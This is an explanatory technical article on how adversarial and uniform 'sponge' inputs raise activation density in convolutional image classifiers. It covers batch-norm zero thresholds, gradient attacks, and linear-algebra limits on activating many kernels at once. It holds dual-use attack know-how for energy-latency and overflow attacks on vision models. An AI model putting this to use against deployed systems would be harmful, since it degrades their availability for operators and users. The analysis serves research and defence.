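# How adversarial inputs steer internal activations at different depths of convolutional networks

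## What does it mean to steer a network's internal activations?

A convolutional neural network turns an image into an answer, usually a label such as "cat" or "stop sign", by passing numbers through a long chain of layers. Each layer uses weights set during training to compute new numbers from the ones it receives. The outputs of the intermediate layers are the network's internal activations. After training, the weights are fixed and only the image changes between runs, so a person who can choose the image has some influence over every activation without changing the network. Steering the activations means choosing an image that makes them large, mostly non-zero, or arranged in a particular pattern.

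Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, studied sponge examples, which are inputs made to raise a network's energy use or latency, and ended with two doubts about how far this influence reaches. An input seems to lose its influence on the values in deeper layers, and even in the first layer, one image cannot easily produce the desired response from all the kernels at once. Assessing either doubt requires some arithmetic and a decision about which property of the activations the attacker is targeting.

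### From pixels to activations

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels: small arrays of weights, often three wide and three high, with one such slice for every input channel. The layer slides each kernel over its input. At every position it multiplies each weight by the input value underneath and adds up the products, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe. If $x$ is the patch under the kernel and $w$ the kernel, the result is their dot product (some layers also add a constant):

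$$z = \sum_{c,i,j} w_{c,i,j}\, x_{c,i,j}$$

The sum is large when the patch has high values where the weights are positive and low values where they are negative. The results from all positions of one kernel form a grid called a feature map, which is one channel of the layer's output. The next layer takes these channels as its input, as the first layer took red, green and blue.

Dumoulin and Visin give the width of a feature map as $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$, where $i$ is the width of the input, $k$ is the width of the kernel, $s$ is the stride (how many values the kernel moves between positions) and $p$ is the padding (how many zeros are added at each border). For an image 224 pixels wide, a kernel of width 7 with stride 2 and padding 3 produces a map 112 wide. An attacker chooses the 150,528 numbers in the image, from which a layer with 64 of these kernels computes 802,816 values.

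Many vision networks then apply batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. During training the operation uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At inference, when the finished network handles new images, it uses fixed estimates of both, and every value $z$ in channel $c$ goes through the same formula:

$$y = \gamma_c\,\frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon_0}} + \beta_c$$

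Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. None of these depends on the image, so the formula is a straight line for each channel, with a slope and offset that were set in training and that the attacker cannot change.

The last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, y)$. Its input $y$ is called the pre-activation, and its output is called the activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

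A small case shows the three steps together. Take one input channel with brightness between 0 and 1, and a kernel for vertical edges:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, the channel has a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.9, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.2. These constants are invented, and we ignore $\epsilon_0$.

| Patch (brightness of the three columns) | Convolution output | Pre-activation | Activation |
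|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dark to bright (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bright to dark (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The kernel's weights add up to zero, so a flat patch of any brightness gives a convolution output of exactly zero. The patch still produces a non-zero activation because the shift is positive. If the shift were −0.2, the flat patch would produce an activation of zero and the dark-to-bright edge would produce 0.8. Whether a unit is active therefore depends on both the match between kernel and patch and the channel's zero threshold, which is the convolution output above which the activation becomes positive. In the table's channel, this threshold is −0.36.

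Pooling layers and residual connections also change how many zeros there are. Pooling layers shrink feature maps by replacing each small window with a single number, its maximum in max pooling or its mean in average pooling. After a ReLU no value is negative, so a window of four values pools to zero only if all four are zero, and pooled maps tend to have fewer zeros than the maps they came from. A residual connection, or skip connection, carries an earlier layer's output past one or more later layers and adds it to their result. Müller and Quiring point out that in ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers built on such connections, the added values usually come straight from a ReLU and so are zero or positive. In most places, the connection can therefore only raise pre-activations or leave them unchanged.

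Depth also widens what each unit depends on. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its value. In the first layer this is just the patch under the kernel. If $r_\ell$ is the width of the receptive field in layer $\ell$, with $r_0 = 1$, then

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{\ell-1}$$

With 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1, ten layers give a receptive field 21 pixels wide; larger strides and pooling make it grow much faster. Receptive fields overlap, which makes an attack harder. Even in the first layer of the stride-1 network, each pixel not near the border belongs to nine patches, so changing it to suit one patch also changes the other eight.

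### Size, density and pattern

"More activation" can mean several things, which a layer with only four units can illustrate. If an ordinary image produces the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), their size, measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), is 4. Activation density is the share of activations that are not zero, here 1/4, and activation sparsity is one minus that share, here 3/4.

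| Activations | Size | Density | Compared with the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 25% | (the ordinary image) |
| (40, 0, 0, 0) | 40 | 25% | ten times the size, same density |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 100% | same size, four times the density |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 4 | 25% | same size and density, different unit |

Activations of (40, 0, 0, 0) would not help an attacker who wants a dense layer, and (0, 0, 0, 4) would not help one who wants the first unit to respond. But these goals are not fully independent. Setting the exact value of every unit also determines the size and density of the activations, so a chosen pattern is the most demanding goal. A chosen activation distribution is less demanding because it fixes the values but not which units have them. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same distribution.

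The word "size" also needs a stated measure. Changing a vector from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2, 2) leaves its Euclidean norm unchanged, doubles the sum of its entries and halves its largest entry.

Real networks have intermediate densities. Müller and Quiring measured an average density after the ReLUs of 0.592 for ResNet-18 and 0.397 for DenseNet-161 on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary photograph already activates more than half of ResNet-18's units on average, which limits how much further density can rise.

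Different harms depend on different properties of the activations. Adversarial inputs cause wrong labels by changing the activation pattern, because the final layers compute the label from each unit's value.

Some hardware and software save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an input that leaves few zeros among the activations removes that saving. How much extra energy this uses in practice is disputed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary GPU code generally does not skip arbitrary zeros. It also cites a later study that could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3% more energy use on the image classifiers it tested.

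Whether a layer's values go out of range depends on the most extreme ones. With a ceiling of 3, the layer (4, 0, 0, 0) would fail and (2, 2, 2, 2) would not, though their norms are equal. Arithmetic with a fixed range cannot hold a number beyond its limits, and encrypted inference, where a server runs a network on data it cannot read, has a similar weakness. The encryption scheme examined in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) allows only addition, multiplication and rotation of arrays, so engineers replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate within a preset interval and diverges outside it. One value beyond the interval can be enough to ruin the output. Kern and colleagues pushed values out of range for 46.7% of test images in the larger of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but for only 0.10%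 in the smaller one. Their networks used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the percentages do not carry over directly to ReLU networks.

### What an attacker may change and know

A hostile input is usually called an adversarial example, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a model predict wrongly while still resembling a valid input to a human. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. The paper's definition fits attacks on labels better than attacks on internal values, since an input that makes the network waste energy may leave the label correct. Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish attacks on integrity, which change the output, from attacks on availability, which make the system slow, costly or unusable.

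*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) specifies an attack by its goal, the changes open to the attacker and the attacker's knowledge. The perturbation budget covers the changes. For a perturbation $\delta$ it is a bound

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $p$ says how to measure the change. Under the maximum norm ($p=\infty$) no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$; under the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) a few pixels may move a lot if the rest stay still. Budgets can include other kinds of change. For their CIFAR-10 experiment Kern and colleagues allowed each pixel value to shift by up to 15/255 of its range and also let the image rotate by up to 17 degrees. An attacker who merely needs some valid image, with no original to stay close to, has no budget of this sort, and Müller and Quiring's energy attacks belong here. Comparing their results with those of an attack confined to a few brightness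 levels per pixel needs care for that reason.

An attacker's knowledge of the network ranges from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute every internal value. In a black-box attack, the attacker normally sees only the system's output, but Müller and Quiring also consider an attacker who measures response time or energy use, and a "blind" attacker who cannot query the target at all. A blind attacker can still build inputs on a surrogate model, a network open to inspection, and hope that they also work on the target. The ability of inputs built on one model to work on another is called transferability.

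Access to a network's parameters makes attacks measurably more effective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. Its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attacks, which have this access, and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

With white-box access the standard tool is gradient-based search. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower that quantity. Projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the standard benchmark attack, repeats one step many times:

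$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big)$$

$J$ is the quantity to increase, $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result to the nearest allowed image if the step leaves $x+S$. In an attack on labels, $J$ is the classification loss, which measures how wrong the output is, but $J$ can also be a function of any values inside the network, as long as it has a useful gradient.

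We can apply this to the flat grey patch from before, with $J$ the pre-activation of the edge kernel, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a maximum-norm budget of 0.03. The gradient has the same signs as the kernel, so the first step darkens the left column to 0.49 and brightens the right column to 0.51. The pre-activation rises from 0.20 to about 0.23. After three steps the columns are at 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53, and the pre-activation is 0.30. A fourth step would exceed the budget, so the projection would return the columns to these values. Within this budget, the activation cannot get close to the 1.2 that a real edge produced. For one kernel and one patch, the largest possible change in the convolution output is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.03 × 6 = 0.18.

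Across many layers, no such formula gives the answer, and the search could in principle get stuck on a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each of two datasets, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other methods relying only on gradients would not do much better. This is decent evidence for the classification loss, but it does not necessarily extend to a $J$ built from internal values, where the choice of $J$ can make the search easy or hopeless. For example, the activation of the bright-to-dark patch is zero and stays zero under any small change, so its gradient is also zero. The attacker has to follow the pre-activation, which does respond, although a budget of 0.03 raises it only from −0.8 to −0.7. Activation density has the same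 problem because it is a count of active units, which a slight change to a pixel usually leaves unchanged. An attacker who wants more active units has to increase some smoother quantity and hope that density rises with it.

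## How does one layer turn pixels into a distribution of activations?

A unit is active when the convolution output at its position passes the channel's zero threshold, which is the same for every position and every image. A channel's activation density is therefore the share of its convolution outputs on the active side of that threshold. An attacker who controls only the image can change the distribution of these outputs but not the threshold.

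### The zero threshold

After batch normalisation, a value is positive when

$$\gamma_c\,\frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon_0}} + \beta_c > 0$$

To isolate $z$, move $\beta_c$ to the other side, multiply by the square root (which is always positive) and divide by the scale $\gamma_c$. If the scale is positive, this gives

$$z > \theta_c, \qquad \theta_c = \mu_c - \frac{\beta_c\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon_0}}{\gamma_c}$$

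Everything in $\theta_c$ is a stored constant, so Müller and Quiring could compute the thresholds of a trained network without running a single image.

If the scale is negative, the division reverses the inequality and the channel is active when $z < \theta_c$. Müller and Quiring give only the first form, $z > \theta_c$. Changing the scale of the channel in the earlier edge-kernel table from 0.5 to −0.5 moves its threshold from −0.36 to +0.36, yet a flat patch with a convolution output of zero still produces an activation of 0.2. Counting negative thresholds therefore shows how many channels are active on flat patches only if the scales are positive. It is safer to check the pre-activation at a convolution output of zero, $\beta_c - \gamma_c\mu_c/\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon_0}$, which is positive exactly when the channel is active there. From here on, the scale is assumed to be positive.

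A threshold can be negative because the shift is positive or because the stored mean is negative, and a negative mean can outweigh a negative shift. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of −1, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of −0.3. Its threshold is −0.7. If its outputs on ordinary images follow a bell curve around −1, only 38% of them pass. An image with no pattern produces an output of zero, which passes with an activation of 0.7.

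Thresholds can also lie so far from the usual outputs that the image hardly affects whether a unit turns on. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) describes networks in which training adjusts only the scales and shifts, leaving the kernels at their random initial weights. Many units in these networks end up always on or always off.

### Why a flat image passes all at once

Take a perfectly flat image with red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$. Every patch away from the border is identical, so a kernel gives the same output everywhere:

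$$z = r\,S_R + g\,S_G + b\,S_B$$

Here $S_R$, $S_G$ and $S_B$ are the sums of the weights in the kernel's three slices. In the first layer described earlier, with 7×7 kernels and maps 112 values wide, 109 × 109 of the outputs in each map are equal, or about 95%. The rest differ because their patches include some of the zeros added as padding. The channel's distribution is therefore concentrated at a single value, and the equal outputs switch on or off together.

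Müller and Quiring use this collapse to explain sponge examples. They argue that most kernels encode a pattern, so an image without a pattern triggers only a small response, and the convolution outputs form a narrow distribution near zero. Where the threshold is negative, batch normalisation moves all of these values above zero, so the ReLU removes none of them. A textured image gives a wide distribution, and the same shift makes only some of its values positive.

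This example uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. Suppose a textured image gives outputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a flat image gives 0 everywhere. Some channels have a threshold of −0.2 and the others have a threshold of +0.2. The last column of the table assumes 65% of the channels have the −0.2 threshold.

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Density at threshold −0.2 | Density at threshold +0.2 | Average over all channels |
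|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (textured) | 58% | 42% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 64% |
| 0 (flat) | 100% | 0% | 65% |

The flat image loses every unit in the channels with a positive threshold. It comes out ahead only because those channels are in the minority. If a share $p$ of the channels has threshold $-t$ and the rest have $+t$, the gain in average density from texture to flat is

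$$(2p-1)\,(1-\Phi(t))$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. With $p$ at exactly one half the gain is zero, and below one half flat images would be sparser than textured ones. The gain also shrinks as the thresholds move outwards. At ±1 instead of ±0.2 it falls from 13 percentage points to 5, because a textured image already passes most of its outputs in the channels with a negative threshold.

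Uniform inputs raise density only if their outputs vary little within each channel and are close to zero across channels. Suppose each channel gives one constant output for the flat image, but these constants vary between channels with a standard deviation of 1 around zero, regardless of each channel's threshold. Then the average density is 52%, the same as for texture. The table also covers this case if its first column is read as the spread between channels.

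The flat image also makes the activations smaller. *Channel Equilibrium Networks for Learning Deep Representation* (2020) derives the mean activation of a channel whose normalised values follow a standard bell curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\beta_c^2/2\gamma_c^2} + \beta_c\,\Phi(\beta_c/\gamma_c)$$

In the 65% of channels with a shift of 0.2, a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation and scale of 1 put the threshold at −0.2. The mean activation in these channels is 0.51 for the textured image and 0.2 for the flat one. The other 35% have a shift of −0.2, which brings the means across all channels to 0.44 for the textured image and 0.13 for the flat one. The flat image activates more units, but its total activation is less than a third of the textured image's.

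The bell curve is a simplifying assumption. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) justifies it with the central limit theorem, since a sum of many inputs tends towards a bell curve as the number of input channels grows. This argument is weak in the first layer, where the uniform-input effect begins, because that layer has only three input channels and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Measured values also have much longer tails. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) examined the normalised values, before scale and shift, in a version of the classifier VGG-16 with batch normalisation and found some beyond 40 standard deviations, which would practically never occur with a true bell curve.

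Longer tails change the example only slightly. At the same standard deviation, a long-tailed distribution has more of its values close to zero. With a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, 62% of values pass a threshold of −0.2 and 38% pass a threshold of +0.2. The textured average becomes 54%, and the gain from flatness drops from 13 points to 11.

### What Müller and Quiring measured

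Müller and Quiring first observed that sponge examples from earlier attack methods and the densest photographs in ImageNet both had large areas of a single colour. To measure this uniformity, they computed the standard deviation of the pixel values within a small window at every position in each image, then averaged the results. A low score means a uniform image. They plotted this score against density on ResNet-18 for 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and 200 sponge examples, half from a genetic algorithm and half from a gradient-based search. The more uniform images had higher density.

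On its own, this plot is weak evidence for a cause, because flat photographs differ from busy ones in other ways and the search methods had selected the sponge examples for their effect on activations. Müller and Quiring ran a more direct test by generating images with every pixel drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation they varied. A small standard deviation, 2 of the 255 brightness levels, gave the highest activation density on all seven classifiers they studied, which came from the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 families. The mean had very little effect, which suggests that the kernels do not react strongly to plain brightness. But using one mean for all pixel values gives images close to grey, so the test does not cover strong colours.

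Uniformity isn't the only property of an image that affects density. Random noise is far less uniform than a photograph by the window score. Its average density is lower on ResNet-18, as expected (0.495 against 0.592), but slightly higher on DenseNet-201 (0.486 against 0.478).

The explanation also requires most thresholds to be negative. Müller and Quiring computed the thresholds for the first ten BN-ReLU sequences in each network, where batch normalisation feeds a ReLU. In common networks such as ResNet, they found more negative values than positive ones. They show the distributions but don't state the share, so the 65% in the example above is only an illustration. When they later fine-tuned ResNet-18 on uniform photographs, the negative thresholds rose slightly and the density on such photographs fell, as the explanation predicts.

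Their most detailed test compares three groups of inputs to ResNet-18: 100 sponge examples from the gradient-based search, the 100 validation photographs with the lowest density, and 100 images of random noise. For the same ten BN-ReLU sequences, they recorded three quantities per channel. The first two are the standard deviation and mean of the values entering batch normalisation, which measure how narrow the channel's distribution is and where it is centred. The third, which they called density gain, is the share of non-zero values after batch normalisation minus the share before it. Convolution outputs are almost never exactly zero, so this measure makes sense only if "non-zero" means "would be non-zero after a ReLU".

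The sponge examples had narrower distributions, channel means more concentrated around zero, and higher gains. The first two are the conditions required in the worked example, and the higher gains are the expected result. Müller and Quiring measured these at the batch normalisation layers, which let them cover the main path through every model and all the skip-connection channels.

Müller and Quiring picked the groups from opposite ends of the density scale, which guaranteed a difference in density. The difference in the convolution outputs is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. The sponge examples kept these outputs small and increased density through the stored constants, rather than by driving the outputs far above the thresholds with wide distributions and large means. The comparison doesn't establish how much of the total gain this accounts for, since Müller and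 Quiring never moved the thresholds while holding the images fixed.

Gu and colleagues describe an attack, SkipSponge, that comes close to that missing experiment. The attacker can edit a trained network and changes its biases, the constants added before the activation functions. This moves the thresholds while the images stay ordinary. Energy use rose by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model and dataset.

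### Kernels that respond to plain colour

A kernel's output on a flat image is near zero only if its weights roughly cancel, which training does not guarantee. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly first-layer kernels respond to patterns of different fineness. They split image patches into principal components, a set of basic patterns ordered by how much each varies across patches, and averaged the squared response of all kernels to each pattern. Trained first layers responded most to patterns of medium fineness and little to very fine or very coarse ones, and a flat patch is the coarsest pattern of all. This response profile barely depended on the random starting weights, with a correlation of 0.99 between runs on CIFAR-10. It was also similar in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 (0.87), and even in networks trained on random labels (0.90).

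The last result suggests that the profile depends mainly on the training images and the training method, and little on the task. Chowers and Weiss proved for a simplified network that gradient descent pushes the first layer towards whitening, where the sensitivity to each pattern is inversely proportional to how much that pattern varies in the training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so flat patches of differing brightness account for most of the variation, and the kernels become least sensitive to them.

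Whitening shrinks a layer's outputs for flat patches but doesn't make them zero. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 components, and after complete whitening each contributes equally to the mean squared output. A flat patch of typical brightness contains roughly one of these components, so its outputs would be about $1/\sqrt{27}$, or 0.19, times the usual size. In the table above, a spread of 0.2 between channels corresponds to a density of 60%, still well above the 52% for texture. Real first layers whiten only the stronger components, so the others contribute less than an equal share and the true ratio is probably higher than 0.19.

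Some kernels are also exceptions to the average over all kernels. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, from different random starting weights. In one copy, the two first-layer channels with the highest mean activation responded to constant areas of black or light blue, but in two of the others, none of the eight most active channels did. Networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in which kernels respond to plain colour and how strongly.

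Some kernels output zero for flat grey but respond to flat colour. Suppose a 3×3 kernel has weights of 1/9 throughout its red slice, −1/9 throughout its green slice and zero throughout its blue slice. Any flat grey image gives an output of 0, pure red gives 1 and pure green gives −1. With a threshold of −0.2, grey and red switch the whole channel on and green switches it off. Such channels may be common. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) classed about 30% of the units in the second layer of a network called VGG-M as colour-selective, and around 20% in deeper layers. However, a colour-selective unit may respond only to a particular shape in that colour, so these figures do not show how many units respond to a flat surface.

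Later layers provide less reason to expect cancellation. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, split the 3×3 kernels of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 into nine basic patterns. The constant pattern and the two simplest gradients together held 79% of the squared weight in VGG-16 and 62% in ResNet-50. Only the constant pattern responds to a flat patch, because the weights in each of the other eight add up to zero. These percentages are therefore upper limits on the constant pattern's share, which is what matters here. Because ResNet-50's first layer uses 7×7 kernels, its figure describes only later layers, which the finding of Chowers and Weiss doesn't cover.

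### Other layers and other networks

The inputs to those later layers also contain no negative values, because they come from ReLUs. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) shows that when a layer's inputs have a positive mean, its outputs in any given channel almost surely have a non-zero mean, even if training started from weights drawn evenly around zero. In the networks it studied, which have no normalisation layers, the squared channel means grew quickly with depth and eventually exceeded the variance. A perfectly flat image still gives narrow distributions in later layers, since each kernel is again applied to the same patch almost everywhere. Müller and Quiring found that these distributions lie near zero in the first ten BN-ReLU sequences of ResNet-18, but the argument about patternless images does not guarantee this.

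Müller and Quiring, who published their analysis at the DLSP 2024 workshop, show these channel measurements only for ResNet-18, citing lack of space, but report seeing the same effect in their other models. Rankings of all 50,000 validation photographs by density in each of the seven networks provide some indirect support. The rankings agreed fairly well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.636, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Some property of a photograph therefore makes it dense in many networks at once. Uniformity is a good candidate, but the correlation alone cannot show that it is the cause.

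Later tests have stayed close to the original set-up. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) compared attacks, including uniform inputs, on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Müller and Quiring had already used both architectures, so the comparison widens the range of training data but does not test networks without batch normalisation.

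In such networks, a channel usually adds a learned bias $b$ to the convolution output before the ReLU, so its zero threshold is $-b$. The arithmetic for the flat image is the same, but the evidence that most thresholds are negative doesn't apply, because all the thresholds that Müller and Quiring computed come from batch normalisation. Normalisation seems to matter here. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) cites an earlier study of fully connected networks in which the models trained with batch normalisation tended to have less sparse activations.

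*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compared untrained networks with and without batch normalisation. With it, most units were active for about half of the inputs. Without it, the units in layer 50 of a plain network were either always active or always inactive. If training preserved that pattern, a flat image would switch very few units in such layers, since hardly any would be close enough to their thresholds.

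If a smoother function such as GELU or Swish replaces the ReLU, almost no activation is exactly zero for any image, so a uniform input has no sparsity to destroy. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that these functions, which many language models use, do not induce strict sparsity. For example, GELU multiplies its input $y$ by $\Phi(y)$, so a pre-activation of −0.2 becomes −0.084, where a ReLU would return zero.

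## Can a single input match many kernels at once?

Müller and Quiring doubt that one image can activate every unit of even the first layer, because it would have to match all the kernels, which respond to different patterns. They did not test this. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because a patch can pass a kernel's zero threshold without looking much like the kernel. One patch can pass every threshold if a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which can be determined exactly in some cases.

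### One inequality per kernel

Write a patch as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers and the layer's $K$ kernels as lists $w_1, \dots, w_K$ of the same length. All $K$ units at this position are active when

$$w_k \cdot x > \theta_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $\theta_k$ is the zero threshold of channel $k$, again with a positive scale. The attacker chooses the $n$ values of $x$, and each kernel adds one inequality.

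Three kernels can conflict even on a patch of two values. The kernels $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ respond to the patch $(a, b)$ with $a$, $b$ and $-(a+b)$, which always sum to zero. So with zero thresholds, no patch activates all three, although any two can be activated together. With thresholds of −0.1, the patch $(0, 0)$ activates all three.

The general rule is a version of Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities. No patch passes all the thresholds exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda_k \ge 0$, not all zero, with

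$$\sum_k \lambda_k w_k = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k \ge 0$$

One half of this is easy to check. If a patch passed every threshold, multiplying each inequality by its $\lambda_k$ and adding the results would give $0 > \sum_k \lambda_k\theta_k$, which contradicts the second condition. In the example, all three multipliers are 1.

Kernels are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, which requires $K \le n$. Such kernels never cancel, so some patch activates all of them, whatever the thresholds. The attacker can even choose the exact outputs. If $W$ is the matrix with the kernels as its rows and $t$ is any list of target outputs, the smallest patch that produces them is

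$$x = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}\, t$$

This result relies only on algebra, so it holds for trained kernels as well as random ones. However, the algebra does not restrict pixel values to a valid range, so the resulting patch may require a pixel far brighter than white.

Vision networks usually subtract the average colour from an image before the first layer, so a patch of zeros is a mid-tone well inside the allowed range. If no threshold is positive, the attacker can shrink any solution towards that mid-tone until it fits the range. Halving the patch halves every response, and half of a number above $\theta_k$ is still above $\theta_k$ when $\theta_k$ is zero or negative. The only obstacle is that image files round each value to one of 256 levels. If some thresholds are positive, the attacker can't shrink the patch freely, because it must stay large enough to reach them.

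### How often random kernels allow a solution

When there are more kernels than patch values, the kernels are never linearly independent, and whether one patch can match them all depends on their directions. Random kernels are a useful benchmark because the probability that such a patch exists has an exact formula. Suppose every threshold is zero and the weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve. Each kernel then divides the space of patches into an active half and an inactive half, with a flat boundary through the zero patch. Together the $K$ boundaries cut the space into regions, and each region contains the patches that produce one on/off pattern.

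Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of regions, $C(K,n)$. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it for the equivalent problem of dividing points into two classes with a plane, by adding one point at a time. Adding one boundary at a time leads to the same formula. A new boundary splits each region it passes through and leaves the others whole. The boundary is itself a space of $n-1$ dimensions, which the existing boundaries cut into $C(K,n-1)$ pieces, one for every region that it splits. Hence

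$$C(K+1,n) = C(K,n) + C(K,n-1), \qquad C(K,n) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{K-1}{i}$$

$K$ kernels have $2^K$ conceivable on/off patterns. Each kernel is as likely as its negative, so the all-active pattern is as likely to be achievable as any other. The probability that some patch activates all $K$ kernels is therefore $C(K,n)/2^K$, a result known as Wendel's theorem. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) expresses this probability as the chance of getting at most $n-1$ heads in $K-1$ tosses of a fair coin.

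A 7×7 patch with three colours has 147 values. By the theorem, the chance that one such patch can match all 64 kernels equals the chance of getting at most 146 heads in 63 fair coin tosses, which is 100%. A 3×3 patch has only 27 values, so the limit falls to 26 heads. Staying within that limit is less likely than not, since 63 tosses average 31.5 heads.

| Random kernels on a 27-value patch | Chance that some patch activates all of them |
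|---|---|
| 27 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 99.998% |
| 54 | 50% |
| 64 | about 10% |
| 128 | less than one in a billion |

The chance is exactly one half when there are twice as many kernels as patch values.

Activating most of a layer's 64 units is much easier than activating all of them, and is enough for an attacker who wants dense activations. One crude method is to use the sum of all the kernels as the patch. Each kernel's response is then its dot product with itself, which is always positive, plus its dot products with the other kernels, which scatter around zero. For independent, normally distributed weights, the expected share of active units is about $\Phi(\sqrt{n/K})$, with $\Phi$ as before. With 64 kernels and 27 values, this gives 74%, or roughly 47 active units, compared with an average of 32 for an arbitrary patch.

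### Opposite kernels in trained networks

Training moves kernels away from randomness in several ways, some of which hardly affect the attacker. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, collected more than 524 million 3×3 kernel slices from 391 trained models and broke them down into principal components. In most groups of models, the slices varied far more along some components than along others. This unevenness alone cannot create or remove a solution, because the attacker can make the patch weaker along patterns where the kernels have large weights and stronger along patterns where they have small ones. Doing so changes the size of the patch, and with it the chance of staying within the pixel range.

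Gavrikov and Keuper also found many structurally similar slices, especially in models trained on medical scans, and many degenerate ones in large networks. Similarity between whole kernels helps the attacker, because two nearly identical kernels with similar thresholds add little more than one inequality. GAN discriminators, which learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, were the networks closest to the random benchmark, and their slices were distributed much like random starting weights.

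Opposite kernels are the clearest source of conflict. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues scaled AlexNet's kernels to unit length and paired each one with the kernel in the same layer that gave the lowest dot product. In the first layer, many kernels had partners that were nearly their negatives, with dark stripes in place of bright ones. Pairing random unit-length kernels the same way gave dot products only slightly below zero. AlexNet's pairs became gradually less opposite over its five convolutional layers.

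Shang and colleagues suggest that the pairs exist because of the ReLU. It discards negative responses, so a network that needs to register both a dark-to-bright edge and a bright-to-dark one has to learn a kernel for each. Their test was to build networks with a modified activation, CReLU, which keeps a copy of every pre-activation $y$ with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(y) = \big(\max(0, y),\ \max(0, -y)\big)$$

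In a network with CReLU in the first four layers, the pairs disappeared and the distribution of dot products matched that of random kernels. This supports their explanation quite well, though the comparison involves only a few networks. With CReLU, one of the two outputs is positive and the other is zero unless $y$ is exactly zero, so no image can raise the layer's density above 50%.

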